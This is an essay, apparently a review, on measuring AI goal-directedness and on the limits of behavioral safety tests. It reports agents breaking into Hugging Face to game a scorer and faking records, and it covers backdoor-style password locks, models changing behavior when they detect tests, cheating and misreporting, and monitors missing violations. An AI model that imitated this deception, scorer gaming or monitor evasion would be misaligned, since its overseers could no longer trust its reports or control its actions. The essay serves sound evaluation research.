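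Reading a system's chain of thought is still behavior-based assessment, because the system writes it, and a system could in principle write reasoning that doesn't match what drives its actions. At least 20% of these agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain commands whose output an agent had faked, apparently as small trials of the method. But the agents discussed this openly in their reasoning and seemed uninterested in falsifying the reasoning itself, which suggests that they weren't writing it for an audience. METR found that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

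METR's three investigators had six days on site, and most transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR describes the weakness of this method at length. The analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch an analysis agent lying, but isn't confident that it would have. Hugging Face and OpenAI have their own records of the intrusion, so METR's account of what the agents did is more secure than its account of why they did it.

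### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Much of this depends on an investigator's judgment, so several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness instead. They have to name a candidate goal first, because almost any behavior fits some goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimizing the candidate goal. The comparison is with a prediction that treats all options as equally likely. Their running example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese. Suppose that each junction has two branches and only one leads to the cheese. If the mouse always takes that branch, the cheese hypothesis predicts every turn perfectly and gains one bit of information per junction over a coin toss. The hypothesis can also allow for mistakes. If the mouse turns toward the cheese 80% of the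 time, the gain is

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits per junction,

and if it turns at random, the gain is zero.

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, even if it is pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how fully a system uses the abilities it has. The researchers first test each ability separately, then calculate how well a system with those abilities would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compare that with how well it actually does. For example, a model may measure blocks accurately when that is the whole task, but take only one careless measurement when it is part of a larger building job, so that it falls short through lack of effort rather than ability. They found that most of the models they tested fell short in this way, and that a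 model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its performance.

This gives a safety assessor information that a success rate doesn't. A model that fails half its tasks while using its full ability may be more worrying than one that fails half because it uses only part of its ability, since a small gain in ability will let the first model succeed more often.

### The mouse without cheese

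The philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They consider the maze with the cheese removed. Since no route leads to cheese, all routes are equally good at obtaining it, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about.

MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system always scores zero on their measure for a goal it can't affect, so neither the mouse nor a stone gets a positive score for pursuing absent cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but this means only that we should treat such a zero as a lack of evidence. An experimenter can then put cheese in the maze and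 watch what the mouse does. This is harder with an AI system whose goal we don't know, because we don't know what to add to its environment.

Another of their objections concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything yellow, and it may want it now or later. Two such descriptions predict different behavior in some situation, so a further test can often tell them apart, but there is always another pair to test. An assessor only needs to settle the distinctions that matter, such as whether an agent wants to pass its task or to be useful to other agents, and can usually ignore whether it wants to pass by noon.

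The objection that applies most directly to the events of July 2026 is that the measure of MacDermott and colleagues treats a system as a single agent whose success doesn't depend on what other agents decide. With two mice in the maze, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. The agents on the message board also had to consider one another, which makes their goals hard to state. Shortly before submitting their work, some of them planted code that would tell the others how the scorer behaved. This could only put their own results at risk, since OpenAI's system shut an agent down once it had submitted, so the goal of passing its own task poorly predicts what these agents did. But METR found that the agent that first proposed the idea deleted its own device minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too great,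 as that goal would predict. Agents that recruited volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, and so little to lose. The best description may be that many agents put their own task first and helped the group when they had little to lose by it, though nobody has tested this against the full record.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network. It is weaker evidence against probes like those in the Sokoban study, where researchers read activations rather than raw weights and fitted the probes to the network they were examining.

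They grant that measures of goal-directedness can still be practical tools if the people using them state their assumptions. They prefer to simulate many agents in realistic surroundings and observe features such as persistence, without attributing goals to them. They accept the objection that people will keep finding new uses for AI agents, which a simulation built around present uses may not cover.

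### Judging an agent by its own map

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Their conduct made no sense under the scorer OpenAI was using, but it did under the one they expected. Behavioral measures usually compare an agent's behavior with the best possible behavior in the real situation, so an agent acting on a false belief can appear to lack a goal.

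Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to correct for this by reading an agent's beliefs from its activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, move toward a goal through square grids with walls. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side, and they showed the model the whole grid at every step.

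The model's behavior was much what we would expect from an agent with a goal. Its moves got worse as grids became larger and more crowded with walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys matter in games. An assessor who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model's goal was to get keys.

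The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid. The reconstructed maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares. They were vague about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average were among the best available moves on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. However, some of these matches would happen by chance because the model had only four directions to choose from.

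A test for plans used another decoder to predict the model's moves from its activations. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time using activations recorded just after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases using activations recorded before the reasoning began. Guessing would do so in 0.1% of cases, but that rate is easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

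This study lacks the causal evidence of the Sokoban study, in which editing the plan changed the moves. Arghal and colleagues found that altering activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, but altering every layer at once, at certain points in the text, did. They say they haven't established that the decoded maps and plans cause the behavior. The maps may be only a by-product, in which case their agreement with the moves would be a weaker guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

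### Staged behavior and the lesson of ape language

Many reports of AI systems with bad intentions come from scenarios that researchers have written. A model reads, for example, that its operators plan to replace it, and the researchers record whether it lies or tries to copy itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers took striking exchanges with their animals as evidence of language. Herbert Terrace, who had run one such project with a chimpanzee called Nim, then studied the video recordings and found that Nim had often been responding to cues from his teachers.

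Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal. They warn against relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions, describing outputs with words such as "pretends" and "wants," and testing for scheming without a clear theory of what counts as scheming. If researchers instruct a model to achieve its goal at all costs and it then lies, it may be following the instruction. It may also be responding to signs that it is being tested.

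Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents, the instructions ruled out the shortcuts they were looking for, and the intrusion happened to a real company. But the warning about language still applies to how people describe the break-in. METR writes that agents expressed "great excitement" when they found the message board, and one of them did write an exclamation in capitals. A model trained on human text can produce that exclamation without having anything like excitement. The fact that the agent began posting on the board is better evidence, because posting is something the discovery led it to do.

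OpenAI reported that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. When OpenAI later ran the tasks with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

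That last figure comes from preliminary experiments by a company with an interest in the result. If it holds up, it supports Christiano's point that a system can be skilled at pursuing something without being fixed on it. It is weaker evidence that instructions reliably control these models, because the original instructions had also told the agents to use only the intended flaw. Even with a hundredfold reduction, some break-ins will still occur if a developer runs enough agents.

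### What the break-in settles

In July 2026, language-model agents overcame one obstacle after another for days, which is what Soares means by wanting in the behaviorist sense. This refutes the argument that the way such agents are built prevents them from pursuing a goal past serious obstacles, whatever turns out to have been going on inside them. Such systems can cause harm, since they have already caused some.

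It is much harder to tell from these events why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI looks for the cause in training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The explanation is plausible because rewarding a behavior tends to make it more frequent. But it comes from OpenAI's own review of its records, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behavior arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and trace them to the conditions of training and use, preferably with independent researchers.

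The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their record can't settle this, because an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test might or might not harm a person for the same purpose, and the agents didn't have to make that choice during those days in July. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could test what it would do.

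## What behavioral tests can miss

OpenAI shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack before anyone could test it further. Developers test other models before release by staging difficult choices and recording what the models do, then generalize to situations that nobody staged. Generalizing from a clean record has a statistical guarantee only if the trials are a random sample of the agent's future work, and nobody can sample work that hasn't happened yet.

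### How many tests it takes to find a trigger

The single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how large the resulting error can be. It compares two models that respond identically to almost every input. On certain inputs, which Srivastava calls triggers, only one of them does harm. A trigger can be an ordinary situation. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on very little snow and is then used by a customer who drives only in a snowy region.

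Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain a trigger, δ the share in real use, and L the extra harm that the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessor runs m tests chosen at random and then estimates the average harm the model will do in use. Whatever method the assessor uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

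The second factor is the chance that none of the m tests contains a trigger. Suppose that L is 1 and that a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 test inputs but in half of the inputs in real use. The true risk is then 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one.

| Tests | Chance that no test contains a trigger | Worst-case expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
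| 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The unsafe model produces 1,000 clean results nine times in ten. An assessor who then reports a risk of zero is wrong by 0.5, though the same report would be right for the safe model. The assessor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. That takes little compute if each test is a one-line question and a lot if each is an agent task that runs for hours, though OpenAI did start tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. An assessor who can guess the trigger needs far fewer tests, just as a week of driving in snow would reveal the problem with the car.

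A good tester doesn't choose inputs at random, but picks each one in the light of earlier results. Srivastava proves a limit for such testers too:

(εL / 4) · (1 − mε).

In the example, this comes to about 0.00002 for 1,000 tests. The proof places triggers at random among the possible inputs, so every input the tester might pick has the same chance ε of being a trigger. No strategy can then do better than picking inputs at random. But triggers are also as rare in use as they are in the tests, so the tester misses very little harm.

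Srivastava's argument that a trigger can be common in use and still impossible to find requires whoever supplies the inputs in use to hold a secret cryptographic key for producing triggers. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a trigger with any realistic amount of computing. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It describes a sabotaged model better than one that developed bad behavior by accident in training. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and don't imply that typical models work this way.

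The paper also considers an inspector who has a probe that detects, with some errors, whether the model is in its harmful mode. To estimate the risk to within r, with a chance of at most η of missing that target, it is enough for the inspector to examine

m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from the tests and as many from real use. Here γ is the probe's accuracy on triggers plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. If the probe is right 95% of the time on both, an estimate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 inputs of each kind.

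The inspector's advantage comes partly from being the only one allowed to sample real use. An outside tester who could sample ten inputs from real use would encounter the trigger with a probability of 99.9%. The theorem also assumes that the inspector already has a probe. Researchers normally train a probe on examples of what it should detect, and an assessor who had examples of the harmful mode would already know about it.

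### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built language models with a lock much like Srivastava's to see whether testers could get past it without the password. They trained the models to do a task well if the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't, so a tester without the password sees only the weak performance. Because the researchers knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovered.

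Further training on a few good demonstrations of a task often restored full performance, and training on one locked task could unlock others, even some with a different password. A handful of examples is too little to teach a difficult skill from nothing, so the skill must have been in the network already. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still often recovered the ability, though less reliably. Assessors would be in the same position if an ability exceeded people's own, because nobody could demonstrate the task.

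In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) developed a more robust way to lock a model's ability behind a password. They trained the model so that its internal representations broke down on the task unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the ability through prompting, further training and steering (altering a model's activations while it runs). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering didn't. On a programming task, only further training recovered it from a model locked this way. The researchers recommend further training whenever an assessor can use it.

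These results don't clearly favor either camp. Someone who retrains a model and then watches what it does is still judging it by behavior, without reading its activations. But retraining requires access to the weights or the developer's training tools, which a tester with only a chat window doesn't have. The one method in the comparison that worked directly on activations did worst. Researchers installed all of these locks on purpose, so the experiments don't show how hard it would be to recover an ability that ordinary training had hidden by accident.

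In a very small-scale study, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on simple colored shapes, leaving one combination of properties out of the training set. For example, a generator might see large red, large blue and small red circles but never a small blue one. During training, they repeatedly checked whether the generator could draw the missing combination. For a period, it failed with ordinary prompts but succeeded when they altered its activations. Ordinary prompts began to work only later.

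A tester who used ordinary prompts during that period would have concluded that the generator lacked the ability, though inspecting its internals could have revealed it. But inputs that exaggerated the wanted property could also bring the ability out early, so an inventive tester might have found it without looking inside. Park and colleagues worked with toy images, so their work doesn't show whether large language models go through similar periods.

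A test can underestimate a model even without a lock or a hidden stage of training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Before that change, an assessor could have run every game thousands of times and become certain of a score that was too low, because repetition reduces chance errors but doesn't correct a poor setup.

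### Guessing what a test is for

Testers who fail to draw out a model's ability underestimate it. Tests of how a model tends to behave can err in either direction, because a model that recognizes a test may act better or worse than it would in actual use.

Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. When the UK's AISI asked Claude Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from records of real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the previous version. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to test something. A setting that seemed real to one generation of models may therefore seem obviously artificial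 to the next. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the model.

Early results suggested that recognizing a test made models behave better. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. If this always happened, tests would make models look safer than they are, and an assessor could treat the bad behavior seen in a test as the least to expect outside it.

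The essay then describes 2026 work by Google DeepMind researchers, who found no such rule. Their Gemini models often recognized that a scenario was artificial, but their behavior then depended on how they interpreted its purpose. Models took more unethical actions when their reasoning described the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. One model called its situation a classic puzzle setup and named blackmail as the solution.

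*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether an agent in the middle of a long task would respect a warning it came across. Hsu and Arnesen work at OpenAI and took the real cases from anonymized records of Codex, the company's programming tool.

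Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Agents respected the warning in 61.3% of runs where their reasoning correctly identified this as the purpose. The figure fell to 22.8% in runs where their reasoning took the purpose to be resisting prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page to give an agent false instructions. A model that guessed prompt injection would plausibly ignore the warning because it would mistake the warning for planted text.

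Those two figures show only a correlation, since runs with a wrong guess might have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The agents in the July break-in had likewise spent days on a scoring program that they wrongly guessed existed.

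The comparison is limited because Hsu and Arnesen could match tests to real cases only roughly and had a small sample of six models, as Infobae also reports. Exame (2026) notes that the awareness figures count suspicions a model wrote down, and are not evidence that it meant to hide anything. A model may also represent internally that it is being tested without writing this down, and the counts would miss such cases.

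OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to choose the more careful of two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning in real use.

In an outside experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the more familiar result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Adding an opening line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's apparent purpose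 matters most. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

The same author was at first impressed by Fable 5.2's honesty. In environments with planted temptations to cheat, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. The author then read the runs more closely and found that some that looked honest contained false descriptions of the model's own solution. When the author tried a public programming task whose exploitable flaws were accidental, Fable 5.2 exploited them. The author thinks it lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of the improvement on planted temptations came from getting better at recognizing them.

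### Suppressing the representation of a test

Researchers can use inspection to investigate what a model would do if it didn't recognize that it was being tested. They compare the network's activations on inputs that look like tests with its activations on similar inputs that don't. The average difference gives a direction in activation space. They then reduce the activations along that direction while the model takes a test, and see whether its behavior changes.

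In the spring of 2026, Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's representations of being tested or monitored. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, this made the model cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression, which was a strict comparison because the older models kept any advantage they got from recognizing the test. The ordinary tests had therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was, but not by enough to change its rank.

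Internal signs of test awareness appeared in about 29% of Anthropic's audit scenarios for Mythos Preview. The summary suggests treating the model's behavior in the other 71% as the more reliable evidence. That is reasonable but limited, because the 71% aren't a random sample. Scenarios that don't make the model suspicious are probably more ordinary, and an assessor also wants to know what a model does when it has an unusual opportunity to cause harm.

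The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 found a wider range of effects. Suppression moderately increased cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, important omissions, and written reasoning that didn't match what the model did. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. If so, the model may be somewhat less honest in use than in tests.

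As a control, the researchers also suppressed directions that should have had no meaning, to check whether simply disturbing the network caused the changes. One of these directions reduced the model's stated suspicions that it was being tested about as much as the real ones did. We therefore can't be sure that removing test awareness, rather than disturbing the network, changed the model's behavior.

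By November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was counting how often a model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the activation readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

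cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the model behaved better or worse in the 43% of transcripts than it would in use, or by how much. Given the experiments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, we can't assume either. For Mythos Preview, readers could at least adjust the verdict on misuse, but the figure for Mythos 5.2 gives them a reason for doubt and no way to correct for it.

### What system cards can support

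Developers publish the results of behavioral tests in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Most readers can't repeat the tests, so they rely on each test having measured what the developer thinks it measured, a property psychologists call construct validity.

One critic of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 found it thorough and candid but thought some of its verdicts were more confident than its methods allowed. One example involves reasoning that the model doesn't write down. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning speculated about satisfying the grader, the program that scored its work, in ways that departed from the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activations in a sample of episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% and signs that it was changing its behavior to exploit the grader in about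 0.5%.

The fair comparison is between 0.1% and 0.5%, because a model can be aware of a grader without gaming it. Anthropic notes that the 0.5% depends on how it worded the question and includes cases it considers harmless. Even so, someone who read only the written reasoning could have missed most of this behavior. Or the activation readings may have picked up something unrelated to grading. In that case, the written record may be more complete than it looks, but the tool for checking it is unreliable. It is unclear from the card which is true.

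The critic also questioned the choice of judges. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.8 ran about 2,600 sessions in which one AI model probed the new model and another scored the result. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 filled these roles, and both belong to the same model family as Opus 4.8. If all three share a blind spot, the probing model may never test for a problem there, and the scoring model may miss one that appears. AISI and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests on a smaller set of scenarios. The critic concluded that readers should have less confidence in the verdict, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

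Anthropic has made similar points about safety tests in general. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." One of Anthropic's examples is a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refused every such conversation would get a perfect score while abandoning people in a crisis. It also notes that scores can change with details like the order of the answer options, and that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

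Incidents outside the planned tests have changed Anthropic's overall risk assessment at least once. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in tests of hacking skill. Those tests were meant to measure capability, but they revealed something about propensity because models did things that nobody had planned to measure.

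### Realistic tests, monitoring and auditor agents

Someone who prefers to judge by behavior can accept all of this and reply that these are faults of particular tests. An artificial test can be replaced with one built from real use. Srivastava's example depends on a trigger that is rare in the tests but common in use, and sampling test inputs from real use removes that difference.

OpenAI has based a method called deployment simulation on this idea. A new model continues anonymized conversations that people had with an earlier model, from the same point. For agents, a separate model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and a record of what the real tools returned. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* contrasts this with traditional tests, which people design to find a particular kind of misbehavior and which therefore lean toward situations that have caused trouble before.

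*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts from simulated deployment with what the models later did in use. The authors focused mainly on kinds of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since for the others a developer could assume that the new model would behave like the old one. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases with changes this large. It also did better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the authors could compare them. These numbers are small, but the result is easier to trust because the models identified the simulation as a test about as rarely as they identified real use as one.

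The method can't cover uses that nobody has tried yet, and it works less well for agents than for conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can still reveal to an agent that it is being tested. The method also requires private conversations, which outside assessors don't have. OpenAI has tried substituting about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but cautions that these older conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones, because people now use these systems differently.

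A developer can also watch the system in real use, where there is no artificial setting for it to detect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of real programming sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or claimed an approval they didn't have. At a 2% rate, an assessor who examines 150 random sessions has about a 95% chance of seeing a given kind of misconduct at least once, which is far less work than running the 30,000 tests in Srivastava's example.

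The assessor has to recognize misconduct when it appears, and there are too many sessions for people to read, so developers use AI models as monitors. Exame reports on an AISI simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of the older GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained violations when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning.

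OpenAI doesn't explain in its card why more information made the monitor worse, or say how many records were involved. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse in the agent's reasoning. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helps to catch problems that aren't visible in the actions alone, so the effect isn't general. But written reasoning can also leave out what decided an answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

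OpenAI lists further limits of monitoring. A change in users or tasks makes it hard to compare one model with the next, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. Very rare failures may take a long time to appear, and the harm has already happened when they do. Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on a warning, and no one acted on OpenAI's early sightings of the agents' message board.

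To find failures that are too rare to wait for or too serious to risk, OpenAI uses "auditor agents", AI agents that use a lot of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave. They can change the task and its surroundings, see how the model responds, and adjust the next attempt. OpenAI reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

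Having an auditor search for failures is a much stronger test than a fixed list of questions, and each failure it finds is real evidence, whatever is inside the model. OpenAI turns some of these findings into fixed tests so that it can compare later models, but those models may recognize the tests. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The model may have no serious failures of that kind, or the auditor, which may be a closely related model, may never have tried the situation that would trigger one.

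## Whether internal structure predicts behavior on unfamiliar inputs

A high test score, like an audit that finds no failures, can leave open how a system will behave on unfamiliar inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

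On new sentences of the familiar kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences chosen so that shortcuts would give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer," which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On swaps of this kind, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copy that scored 0% gave the shortcut's answer every time.

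All 100 copies had the same architecture and training data and behaved almost identically on familiar inputs, so the difference lay in what each had learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues later found this difference in the weights. They grouped two copies together if gradually blending one's weights into the other's never produced a model that was bad at the task. These groups almost exactly matched the division between copies that used grammar and copies that relied on shared words. The weights alone don't show which group uses grammar, but testing one copy from each group would.

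McCoy and colleagues discovered the variation with a behavioral test, which supports judging by behavior. But they could write that test only because researchers had already guessed the shortcut. Inspecting a system's internal structure would help most where nobody has made the right guess.

### Checking whether a model uses its usual method

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing how a model solves familiar problems helps predict when it will get unfamiliar ones wrong. Most of the experiments used Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

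One of their tasks is a puzzle about names. The model reads something like "Anna and Ben were working at the bakery. Ben decided to give a cake to" and has to supply the name that appears only once, which is Anna. The method has four steps:

1. Write down an account of how the model solves the task. Earlier research suggested that it works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then produces the name in that position.
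2. Find where the model stores this intermediate result. The researchers copy part of the activations from one familiar prompt into another and see whether the answer changes as the account predicts. If the copied part carries the value "second," the model should now answer "Ben" to the bakery prompt. A search procedure finds the part for which such swaps work most reliably.
3. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with names in Chinese, and take the contents of the same part.
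4. Copy those contents into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the answers change as predicted, the model has probably used its usual method on the unfamiliar prompt, so its answer there is probably right. The more reliably the swaps work, the higher the score.

Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. An inspector can use it without knowing the right answer to the unfamiliar prompt or having any examples of wrong answers.

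They measured success by AUC-ROC (also written AUROC), the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a method gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. AUC-ROC measures only how well a method ranks answers, so even when it is high, an assessor may not know how high a score an answer needs before it should be trusted.

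The five tasks were the name puzzle, deciding whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering exam questions from the MMLU collection, and following an instruction to hide any knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that kept the correct way to solve it the same but made the model less accurate. The main alternative to their method was the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its output, which an assessor can use without looking at activations.

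| Change to the task | AUC-ROC of confidence | AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices in a different currency | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| City examples in the prompt all from Vietnam | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| City examples in the prompt all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Longer passages from Harry Potter | 0.931 | 0.860 |

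The confidence figures are for the best of the four versions Huang and colleagues tried. Across the ten changes in their main comparison, counterfactual simulation did best on eight and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

In the two rows about cities, inspection predicted errors better than the model's confidence did only when accuracy fell sharply. With Vietnamese examples, accuracy barely changed (from 90% to 89%), and confidence predicted errors as well as inspection did. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence predicted errors much less well, while inspection worked as well as before.

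The method depends on a good account of how the model does the task. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the account covered only how the model picks an option. Huang and colleagues concluded that inspection had no advantage on these questions. Confidence did slightly better than inspection on familiar questions (0.810 against 0.785), but inspection did better when they added a misleading option.

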